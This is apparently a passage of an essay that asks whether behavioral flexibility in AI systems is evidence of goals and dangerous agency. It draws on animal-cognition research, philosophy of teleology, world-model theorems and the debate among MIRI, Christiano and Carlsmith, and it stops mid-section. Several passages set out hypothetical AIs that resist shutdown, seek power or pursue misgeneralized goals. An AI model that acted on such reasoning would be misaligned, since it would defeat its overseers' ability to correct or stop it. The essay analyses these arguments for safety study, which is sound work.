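# Behavioral flexibility under novel conditions as a sign of dangerous agency in AI systems

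## What the question asks

Researchers who study animal behavior use the term *behavioral flexibility* for the ability to find another way to the same result when circumstances change, instead of repeating a fixed routine. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) see this ability in a machine as a warning sign. They reason that an AI system that copes with a situation nobody trained it for is probably pursuing a goal, and that a capable system that pursues goals may be dangerous. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: how much an observer can learn about a system's goals by watching it cope, and how much danger follows from its having goals at all.

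Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a motion-sensitive light switch as an example of a thing with almost no agency, because it only has a fixed response to a stimulus. It turns the lamp on whether a person, a cat or a curtain moves, and rearranging the room doesn't change that response. Great-tailed grackles, an invasive species of bird, are more flexible. In the experiments that *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* reports, each grackle learned a preferred way of getting food out of a box with several ways in. When that way stopped working, the researchers measured how long the bird took to switch to another.

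Behavioral flexibility means changing what one does when circumstances change, in a way that still gets a result. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird* (Logan, 2016) requires the change to come from past learning or from knowledge of causes. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan, 2017) calls behavior flexible only if experience can alter the rule that connects trigger and response, which excludes behavior that merely responds to the environment. A male fruit fly, for example, goes through a rigid courtship sequence that only the scent of a receptive female sets off. An animal with half a dozen such routines, each with its own trigger, looks versatile even though every routine is rigid. The distinction probably matters more for AI than for flies, because a system trained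 on a very wide range of situations may have a ready-made response to one that looks new to the person testing it.

*Innovation* is narrower than flexibility. It means solving a problem with a new behavior, or with an old behavior in a new situation. Flexibility also includes holding back a behavior that used to work, as *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* points out. For example, a grackle that leaves a blocked door for one it already knows how to open is being flexible but not innovating.

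### What counts as a new situation

In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to make it useful. An *AI agent* takes actions as well as producing answers; most current ones are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks an agent for a movie ticket. The agent might check the schedules, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and buy the ticket, though nobody spelled out those steps.

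A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which such a system trained and those it now meets. *Generalization* is performing well after one. Both definitions leave open what sort of difference is involved, and it turns out to matter a good deal. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of an agent's interaction with its environment into a product of probabilities:

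p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Read from left to right, the factors describe an agent that is in a state *s* and gets an observation *o* of it, which may be incomplete. The agent uses its policy π to pick an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* and gives a reward *r*. A shift has occurred when the product differs before and after some moment, which requires at least one factor to have changed.

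Four of the factors concern what the agent encounters and perceives: the state it starts from, the observation it gets, the dynamics of the environment (what its actions lead to) and the reward. The fifth is the agent's own policy, which can change while the environment stays the same, for instance when engineers move a trained system to cheaper hardware that rounds numbers more coarsely.

Wibowo and colleagues illustrate all five with a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves from cell to cell past obstacles toward a target and sees only nearby cells.

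| What changes | During training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts at the bottom | It starts on the right; target and obstacles stay where they were |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 for a move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |
| Observation | The agent sees nearby cells where they are | The view slides by one cell in both directions and wraps around at the edges |
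| Policy implementation | The agent chooses using exact values | It chooses using rounded values |

They ran three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) for 250 attempts at the task, made one of these changes, and let the learning continue for another 150 attempts. Every change lowered every algorithm's success rate compared with runs in which nothing changed, but the hardest changes differed by algorithm. DQN recovered best from moving obstacles, which hurt PPO most. Displacing the view caused a sharp drop in success for DQN and A2C but only a small one for PPO. DQN's average success over the whole run was 0.687 with no change, 0.616 with moving obstacles and 0.479 with the displaced view.

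The ranking is weak evidence, since the agents and their world are very small and there were only five runs of each agent. Even so, a claim that an AI system "handles novelty" is hard to interpret until the tester has said what was new. It also helps to know when the tester measured performance. Wibowo and colleagues measure it immediately after the change, before the agent can learn from it, and separately measure how the agent recovers as it learns more. The grackle at its box is recovering through learning, since it has to find out by trying that the old way no longer works.

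Reward differs from the other entries in the table because changing it can change what counts as success. If the starting point or the obstacles change, success still means reaching the target. If a new reward changes what counts as success, an agent that skillfully keeps producing the old result is making a mistake. An agent that has stopped learning and does not observe its reward will behave exactly as before.

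### From flexibility to goals, and from goals to danger

The worry rests on two inferences, first that flexible behavior shows a system has goals, and then that having goals makes it dangerous. Either can fail while the other holds, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system selects its actions for their outcomes and uses its capabilities to bring about a given outcome. Chai and Railton also treat it as a matter of degree. It is one of their seven dimensions of agency, which include planning, learning and autonomy, and each system has its own profile across them. They are willing to grant a little agency even to a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

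Inferring goals from flexible behavior can be a mistake, because something much simpler than a goal may produce that behavior. *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that illustrates this, although it was built for another purpose. The simulated animal has ten possible responses, each with a strength that rises by a tenth when the response earns a reward and falls by a tenth when it doesn't. The program then rescales the strengths so that they add up to one. A formula converts strengths into probabilities of responding, and a single number in it, *u*, controls how. When *u* is negative, the animal favors a leading response out of proportion to its strength, even before that strength has grown very large.

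Once the simulated animal chose the rewarded response nine times out of ten, Lea and colleagues rewarded a different response instead, so the animal had to change its preference. This kind of test is called *reversal learning*. The simulated animal needed about 86 responses on average to master the switch with *u* at −1, and about 193 with *u* at +1. The difference seems to come from how dominant the previously rewarded response had become. Its strength was 0.64 with *u* at −1 and 0.98 with *u* at +1, so the alternatives had a smaller gap to close when *u* was −1.

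Lea and colleagues tentatively suggest that a lower *u* corresponds to greater flexibility. A lower *u* also sped up the original learning, so the effect could equally be called quickness. But the program has ten strengths and a rule for adjusting them, and nothing in it represents food or what any response leads to. Anyone who credits it with a goal has to say where the goal is or explain why that does not matter.

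*Dangerous agency* is capable pursuit of an outcome that people did not intend and cannot easily correct, so having goals is not enough to make a system a dangerous agent. The sponge larva, even if it has goals, is not capable enough to threaten anyone. A driverless taxi that finds its way around a closed road is more capable, but it is heading for the address its passenger gave it. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of present AI agents come mostly from the people who operate them, and that the agents' own latitude is in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

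Letting an AI system choose how to reach a goal is still risky. People do so because they cannot specify every step in advance, but the system may pursue an acceptable goal by unacceptable means. Training can also give a system a goal other than the intended one, which it then pursues competently in a new setting. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

Danger also depends on the difference between *capability*, what a system can do when it applies itself fully, and *propensity*, what it tends to do when it has a choice. Lea and colleagues describe research on 70 European shags, a species of diving seabird, that illustrates this difference. Individual birds returned to their own patches of open water far more often than chance would predict, although nobody was defending the other patches and birds like these are equally capable of reaching and using them. The habit may have benefited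 them, since the more repetitive females tended to hatch their eggs earlier and were in better condition. Someone who only watched where a shag went would badly underestimate how many places it could feed. With AI, a tester can also make the opposite mistake of inferring propensity from capability. Pushing a system to solve a hard new problem by any route shows what it can do, but reveals little about what it will do in ordinary use.

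An inflexible system can also be dangerous, even if it lacks dangerous agency. A land mine, for example, has only one response.

### Why look at animals

Researchers who study animal minds have spent more than a century trying to infer what lies behind the behavior of subjects unlike themselves. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that people who test AI systems should learn from that experience, because researchers have both overestimated and underestimated animals. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed able to do arithmetic, but his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answer. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, after dogs failed a test in which an experimenter moved a reward inside a container and left it somewhere out of sight. Later work found that the dogs were following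 the container, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects.

Voudouris and colleagues see a similar trap in tests of language models on sums with large numbers. The models receive text in chunks, so "100" may arrive as a single symbol, and their arithmetic improves greatly when researchers reduce the problems this causes.

Animal researchers have also spent the longest testing the inference from flexible behavior to a rich inner mechanism. Mikhalevich and colleagues write that the field often treats flexible behavior as the "gold standard" of evidence for abilities such as planning, and that nobody had systematically defended the link. Simpler mechanisms can often account for the same behavior. For example, chimpanzees are excellent at predicting what other chimpanzees will do. Some researchers conclude that chimpanzees understand what others believe and want, while other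 researchers reply that the chimpanzees are responding to outward cues. Decades of experiments have not settled the question.

When explanations fit the behavior equally well, the usual response is to prefer the simpler one. Mikhalevich and colleagues reject that as a general rule. They would decide between the explanations by gathering more evidence, including evidence about the animal's evolution and ecology, and they think flexible behavior could then count as reliable evidence under certain conditions. This approach does not transfer well to AI systems, which have no evolutionary lineage to compare with others. The argument for AI would have to rest instead on what developers do have, which is the system's training record and direct access to its internal workings.

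The term "behavioral flexibility" has been used in several ways. The earliest significant use that Lea and colleagues could find is from 1969, when Poirier applied it to Nilgiri langurs, monkeys of South India. Troops ate different foods, and the food supply explained only part of the difference. The rest was due to learned traditions about which foods were acceptable, so Poirier argued that instinct alone could not account for the monkeys' behavior. Later researchers tied the term to particular tests, especially reversal learning and puzzle boxes with food inside. Lefebvre and colleagues instead counted published reports of birds feeding in new ways and related the counts to the size of the forebrain. By the end of 2018, one database listed 1,867 publications that used the term. More recently, Lukas (2024), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve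 their behavioral flexibility*, applied reinforcement learning models to birds that go through repeated reversals, while *Cognitive reserve and adaptive resilience* extends the term to how people cope with stress and regulate their emotions. Lea and colleagues still find a core meaning, a trait that frees an animal from the constraints of instinct and lets it adapt efficiently, but different measures of it often give inconsistent results.

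There are roughly four views on what flexible behavior in an AI system shows. The first is that having a goal simply means pursuing an outcome flexibly, so it is close to true by definition that a flexible system has goals. Skeptics answer that coping with new conditions shows only competence. Others think the danger depends on what generalizes, since a system may keep its skills in a new situation but stop pursuing the intended goal. Still others, drawing on animal research, doubt that flexibility is a single trait. If it isn't, a good score on one test of flexibility may be a poor guide to performance on another.

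## The view that flexible pursuit of an outcome is what having a goal means

If having a goal just means pursuing an outcome flexibly, a tester who has seen a system do this enough can conclude that it has the goal, without examining its internals or settling whether it feels anything. This view and most of its difficulties are much older than today's AI.

### Torpedoes, blood and the square root of two

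*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes describing machines and living things in the same terms, by their inputs and outputs rather than their internal structure. It calls active behavior purposeful when an observer can interpret that behavior as directed toward a final condition, such as contact with another object. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its hands don't move toward any particular final condition.

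*Negative feedback* guides the torpedo. It steers in response to the gap between where it is heading and where the target is, and so corrects its errors. Some purposeful behavior is too quick for feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is over before the frog could see that it had missed. Other behavior adds prediction. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

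Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is a vague test. They defend it by pointing out that a person who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose, not the sequence of muscle contractions. This argument is persuasive about people, but it doesn't help much in deciding which machines to count as purposeful.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later made the test more exact by looking for two signs, which Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behavior is *plastic* if it can reach the goal state by different routes or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts to anything that would keep the system from that state. The standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, and its muscles adjust how fast they release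 it, until the level returns to normal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) still relies on these two signs and holds that goal-directedness requires no intentions.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two definitions of a goal that Nagel rejected, both based on what is inside the system. One required a mental representation of the goal, which seemed wrong for a tadpole developing into a frog. The other required an internal program, such as a genetic one, and Nagel's main complaint was that observers recognize goal-directed processes without seeing the program. Okasha thinks this complaint confuses how people can tell that a process has a goal with what it means for the process to have one. He seems to be right. If a goal is really something inside an AI system, flexible behavior may still be good evidence of it, but that evidence could mislead, because behaving flexibly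 would not be the same as having a goal.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a more general version. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations (its *basin of attraction*) toward a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. A construction crew with a blueprint is an example. If someone removes a few walls, the crew rebuilds them and still finishes the house.

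His simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It repeats one step over and over:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the program changes x to 1.004 and continues until x reaches about 1.41421. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or produce nonsense after such an interruption.

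Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, but he overstates the size of this one when he says that any starting number will do. If someone overwrites x with −1, the program settles on the negative root. If they overwrite it with 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last. A tester who tried only numbers between 1 and 10 would see the program recover every time and would not learn where it stops recovering.

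### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Nagel did not want to say the marble has a goal, because then nearly every process would have one and the word would be useless for telling processes apart. So he also required that the variables controlling the system be independent of one another, which Suppes (1980) called reasonable in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*.

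Bedau tests several readings of that requirement on pendulums. If two independent variables are enough, a weight hanging from a rubber band has a goal, since the band's length varies with the temperature. If the system needs two independent forces that bring it back, a steel weight swinging above a magnet has a goal, since both gravity and magnetism pull it to the bottom. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated rules out the magnetic pendulum, but it also rules out the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood separately. Bedau attributes these problems to the attempt to define goals in purely descriptive terms, with no mention of value.

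Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, and a ball with a robot looking after it as a stronger one, because the robot can also lift the ball over a barrier. The two also differ in *retargetability*, which is whether a tiny change would make the system head for a different target just as reliably. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could send the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to the ball alone would do that. Flint reserves the term "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class of systems. He counts a tree as an optimizing system because it can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base, but he doesn't count it as an agent.

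Anyone who defines goals by flexible pursuit therefore has to decide whether the marble has one. If it does, very simple things can have goals, and discovering that an AI system has one is no cause for alarm by itself. Otherwise, having a goal must depend on something other than flexible pursuit. It is probably more defensible to accept that the marble has a goal and treat having a goal as a matter of degree. The simulated animal of Lea and colleagues, which found the rewarded response again after a switch, would then have a goal in a very slight sense, and a chess program in a much stronger one.

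Nagel had doubts about which systems count as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed because each was heading for its natural place. Better physics explained these motions without goals. Engineers who thoroughly understood an AI system might also stop describing it as having goals, but this would not make the system safer, just as a torpedo is no less dangerous to a sailor who knows how its steering works.

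### Why long tasks might require wanting

The best-known defenders of the view today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. In *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward a certain sort of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as things change. This is wanting in a *behaviorist* sense, which means that only behavior counts, whether or not the AI also has humanlike feelings.

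Yudkowsky has illustrated this idea with a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it threw out a load of oranges, went to the pantry, filled itself with apples and found a power outlet, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, even if they didn't know how it worked.

Soares uses this sense of wanting to answer people who had noticed that chatbots did not seem to want much, and who took that as evidence against the worry about dangerous agency. He replies that chatbots were also bad at long tasks, and that the two facts are nearly the same fact. Long projects run into surprises. A biology researcher, for example, can't write down the whole plan in advance, because each experiment depends on the last result, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly large. The researcher has to keep making new plans, and those plans will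 only finish the project if they keep aiming at the same thing. Someone who took up a different question after every setback would not get far with any of them. Anything that reliably finishes long projects will therefore look as if it keeps returning to a target whatever gets in its way.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior." Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever its opponent does but changes its plans as soon as a move spoils them. MIRI also predicted that AI systems would appear more goal-directed as they got better at long tasks, and cited OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned more than earlier ones, as an early sign.

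The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, partly because much of it is true by definition. But the definition leaves open how long the target lasts. A system that pursues a cure for one disease while that is its assignment, and something unrelated the next day, wants each thing in the behaviorist sense for as long as the assignment runs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that arguments about danger need a kind of wanting that a new instruction would not replace. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, also challenges the step from behavior to goals rather than the step from goals to danger. Its author readily grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

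*The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, is Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how wanting begins. Its first example is a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F but cannot learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The next example is a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, then goes inside to inspect the burrow before taking the cricket in. While she was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. He did this some forty times in a row, and each time she dragged the cricket back and checked the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions.

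The second wasp looks more purposeful, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that she may have been following a slightly better rule about when to skip a step. They argue that rules and goals still differ in how well they generalize. A driver who has memorized "sharp left at the gas station" can make one trip, while one who has learned the street map can plan a route between places that were never on the same trip before. The map is a simple *world model*, an internal representation of how actions lead to consequences. A planner also searches through possible actions and ranks the results. Even a limited ability to plan is useful well below human intelligence, so evolution kept producing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to do the same.

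### Why the target may not be the intended one

Soares argues that even if training for long tasks produces something that has wants, it need not want what its developers trained it for. The supplement's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* uses the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and it could in principle have given them a single overriding desire for descendants. Instead, people got separate desires for things like hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends. Pursuing those things stubbornly was good for reproduction until the environment changed and people invented birth control. MIRI makes the same point with sweet and fatty flavors, which were reliable signs of good food until people could manufacture junk food.

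Training rewards a system for what it does, so two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same score. A new situation may be the first in which those goals lead to different actions. A system that had learned the unintended goal would then pursue it, which is called goal misgeneralization, and would already be good at overcoming obstacles.

This shows that a mismatch is possible. MIRI makes the stronger claim that a mismatch is very likely, and that claim relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. Nothing in evolution checked what early humans wanted or corrected them when they wanted the wrong thing. Developers can at least try to do both, though MIRI doubts that present methods reach beyond surface behavior. MIRI also grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the relevant similarity is that both settle on whatever simple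 solution works first and build on it.

### What the theorems about world models prove

There is mathematical support for the idea that robust success requires a model of the environment, not just a fixed sequence of actions. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes some features of its environment and makes a decision, which a *utility function* then scores. The distribution shifts in the paper are interventions on the environment, such as fixing a variable at a certain value, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible score.

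They make the following assumptions:

- The agent keeps its regret low under a very large set of shifts, and can choose a different policy for each.
- Its decision affects the score directly, without changing the other variables that the score depends on. Someone betting on the weather fits this description, but a farmer irrigating a field does not.
- No single decision rule is best in every environment, since otherwise a fixed habit would be enough.

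Richens and Everitt prove that, except in some finely balanced cases, the agent's policies then contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the score. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect and approximate if it has a little regret.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent gains a point by carrying an umbrella when it rains and loses a point by carrying one when it stays dry. If the chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Now suppose that the weather takes its natural course with probability q, and that otherwise someone makes it rain. The value of carrying the umbrella becomes

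q(2p − 1) + (1 − q)

and the best decision switches where this equals zero, which is where p = 1 − 1/(2q). If the agent stops carrying its umbrella once q rises above 0.625, the chance of rain must be 0.2. An observer has learned the agent's forecast by watching its choices.

Other interventions reveal what causes what. If someone pushes a barometer's needle down by hand, an agent that still scores well will leave its umbrella at home, so we can infer from its choices that the needle does not cause rain. An agent that had only learned that low needles and rain go together would expect rain and carry an umbrella it didn't need.

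In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules that let the agent get from any state to any other. The agent is given a goal, possibly with many steps, and achieves it nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They show that an observer can use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

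The method is to offer the agent an either-or goal. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. The agent must pull it 100 times, and before starting it chooses whether to aim for at most k openings or for more than k. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. It switches near 70, which gives an estimate of the lever's probability of opening the door. Longer goals give better estimates, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the goal's length. Richens and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for an agent that cares only about its next step, which is consistent with Soares's emphasis on long tasks.

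But neither theorem shows where a goal comes from. Richens and Everitt start with a utility function and define success by it. In the umbrella example, the observer had to know the payoffs, because the same switch at 0.625 would also fit an agent that lost three points for carrying an umbrella it didn't need and lived where the chance of rain was 0.6. Further tests could distinguish these possibilities, but only if the observer already assumed that the agent was trying to maximize something.

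In the later theorem, the goal always comes from outside the agent. The agent must be as good at keeping the door shut as at opening it, so it is extremely retargetable in Flint's sense and needs no preferred outcome of its own. The proof therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such an agent has a model of the world that can serve many goals, but not their claim that it will persistently pursue one of them.

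"World model" also has a weak meaning here. An observer could recover the information from the agent's choices, but the agent doesn't have to consult anything like a map when it chooses. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. The theorems also assume success across a huge set of shifts or goals, so a tester who has seen an AI system cope with a few dozen new situations cannot simply apply them.

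### From goals to danger

The argument that a system pursuing a lasting, unintended goal is dangerous relies on subgoals that are useful for almost any aim, which researchers call *instrumentally convergent*. Power is the standard example. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the usual claim that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore seek it.

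MIRI illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person about to switch the AI off, because the ball is more likely to reach the top if the AI keeps running. Changing the AI's goal would also leave the ball at the bottom, and more resources would help to get it up. The AI can act on all of this without a survival instinct, as long as it treats interference as another problem to solve. Flexibility matters here because a system that can find a way around a closed road might also find a way around its operator's attempts to stop it.

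Counting outcomes shows why the claim might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, staying on would be better in 99 cases out of 100.

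The count assumes that all goals are equally likely. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they may be able to train a system to rank shutdown first whenever its operator asks for it. Whether they would succeed depends on whether training produces the intended goal, so someone who rejects MIRI's pessimism about training has little reason to accept the count.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, separates several conditions that the full argument for existential risk requires. The system has to be highly capable and pursue its goals consistently over long periods. It needs *situational awareness*, meaning it knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. Its goals have to differ from what people want, and it has to seek power to achieve those goals. A test of flexibility bears on some of these conditions more than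 others. An agent that recovers quickly when a website changes its layout has shown some capability, but it may not know that anyone could switch it off.

To be dangerous, the goal also has to extend far enough into the world. Stockfish pursues winning chess positions about as persistently as a system can, but no chess move can stop someone from switching it off. An AI system with access to money, computers and people has far more ways to interfere with its operators, so a convergent subgoal such as avoiding shutdown could matter in more ways.

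A useful thing is not always worth pursuing. Having more pieces helps with almost any plan in chess, yet Stockfish will give up its queen if that wins the game. Similarly, a system that could finish its task before anyone switched it off would gain little by resisting shutdown, and might lose a lot if people noticed. MIRI accepts that resistance may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than the people dealing with it. It fears a system smarter than they are, which might lose very little by resisting.

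## The view that flexibility shows competence and nothing more

Suppose someone asks a language model how to keep a failing restaurant open. The model suggests a plan, and when the landlord raises the rent, it suggests a different one. If the person then asks how to close the restaurant quickly, the model will probably plan for that just as well. On the view that flexibility shows only competence, the model is good at working out which actions lead to a given result, and the person asking chooses the result.

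### Asking the same system for something else

Christiano made this argument in 2023, in reply to Soares's claim that being good at long tasks goes with wanting things. Suppose a system is good at finding actions that lead to some outcome X, and someone asks it for Y instead. If it keeps steering toward X, it wants X in a way that should worry people. If it switches to Y, it may only be applying a general skill at predicting consequences.

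The system's policy can be written as π(a | s, g), the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s* when its instruction is *g*. Soares sees evidence of wanting when the system gets around obstacles that change *s* while *g* stays the same. Christiano asks what happens when *g* changes. A system might cope with every change in *s* and still drop X as soon as somebody asks for something else.

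Christiano also accused Soares of shifting between two senses of "want." In the first, a system wants X if it finds ways around obstacles after someone asks it for X. Christiano pointed out that language models could already do this and that nobody disputed that they could. The usual arguments about danger rely on the second sense. They assume that people can't control what an AI wants, and that an AI that wants something will undermine their tests and safety measures. But if a new prompt gives the system a new aim, people do have control. So showing that long projects require the first kind of wanting doesn't show that they require the dangerous kind.

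Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about chess programs. If a chess program wants to win, we can't predict much about how an AI will behave in the world from the fact that it wants something, because the program does nothing when its opponent tips over the board. If it doesn't want to win, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who defended Soares, agreed that an AI would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and people could see what that was, but he still called this wanting. He thought people should settle whether AIs that do long tasks also want things before arguing about whether those wants will be visible and controllable. He thought that language models running as agents already wanted things to some degree, and that later systems would want things more.

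Kokotajlo's definition is probably clearer, because it separates having a goal from having a goal that people cannot change. But it makes the first inference much less alarming. If a system counts as wanting whatever its user last asked for, finding that it wants something does not show whether it would resist a new request. Ryan Greenblatt, arguing on Christiano's side, said that if this was all Soares meant, he would rather just show people examples of agents achieving goals and warn them that more competent agents would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly how he explained the problem.

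Christiano accepted that future AI systems might want things in the dangerous sense. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different contexts might come to want reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. He expected this tendency to grow with competence in general and saw no special connection to long tasks.

Separating the skill from the aim raises a further difficulty. Soares had argued elsewhere that a system that only answers questions could not plan a whole research project in advance any more than a person could. It might instead recommend running another reasoner that responds to events as they happen, or it might take in a stream of observations and return one small action at a time, without people being able to tell what each action was for. In both cases, people would be relying on whatever was choosing the actions.

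Critics replied that asking many times is not very different from asking once, since a user who asks each morning what would best lead to X can ask about Y the next day. That seems right about the system's aim. But Soares's point about oversight is also good, because being able to change the question is less useful to a user who can't tell which question the system is answering.

### How long a goal lasts and how far it reaches

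A real goal can still be too short-lived or too narrow to be dangerous. One participant in the discussion compared many human desires to an apple pie business, which forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to protect itself. Another replied that the owner's desire for money would outlast the pies. Someone who watched the business find a new supplier during an apple shortage would learn that it was flexible, but not whether it would resist closing or what the owner would do next.

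The same discussion included a proposal for having an AI complete long projects without long-term goals. The AI works on a project for six months, and a person rates each hour of its work by how promising the actions look. The AI might then aim only to do things the reviewer will approve of, even though it adapts to setbacks throughout the project. The reviewer's ratings would sometimes differ from what was best for the project, so this method could be less effective than training on the final result. Nobody in the discussion showed how much less effective it would be.

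Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* develops the case further in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It argues that power is mainly useful to an agent that cares about consequences and has enough time to benefit from it. Much useful AI work doesn't require such an agent. For example, AI systems with short horizons could monitor other systems for suspicious behavior or help with AI safety research. And a company that wants results over several years has no obvious reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe.

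Some users will still want an AI to pursue a distant outcome tenaciously. Carlsmith thinks an AI could do this because it follows instructions, without valuing the outcome for its own sake. He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because that is what being virtuous involves. The AI would pursue long-term outcomes only when instructed to, and other copies of it would have other instructions.

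Carlsmith's AI would also judge each action by whether that action follows its instructions now, not by how much instruction-following it leads to over the AI's lifetime. If someone ordered it to shut down, it would obey. A system that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible would have a reason to refuse, because it could follow none after shutting down.

Until that order comes, a tester might not be able to tell this AI from one that cares about the project itself. Both would replace a bankrupt supplier and rewrite a schedule that had slipped. They would behave differently if someone canceled the project, but an ordinary test of flexibility gives nobody a reason to cancel it.

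Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complicated preferences, at least one of which will be open-ended, so that more resources would always help to satisfy it. Carlsmith replies that they haven't given a strong argument for expecting so many different preferences. Even if one is open-ended, others may outweigh it, such as an aversion to deceiving people or to what would happen if the AI tried to take power and failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion partly by imagining an AI so dominant that taking over would have almost no downside for it.

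Carlsmith concedes several limits to his case. An AI that has to obey the law will find it harder to make money than one that doesn't, so pursuing money tenaciously is in tension with obeying the law. It might also find a harmful strategy that its rules do not forbid. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks that relying on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power "seems extremely dangerous." He does show that an AI could in principle do useful work over long periods without a lasting goal, so seeing an AI do such work is not enough to establish that it has one.

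### New to whom?

A situation can be new to the person who invented it without being new to the system. Suppose a tester writes a puzzle about taking a robot, a cat and a battery across a canal in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. This could easily be the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, which a language model has probably encountered many times. Solving it would then show how broad the model's training was. The tester would have even less reason to conclude that the model had a goal.

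Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses several experiments that help show how far this objection goes. The paper distinguishes whether a language model represents the world from whether it has the kind of dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. The experiments mostly concern the first question.

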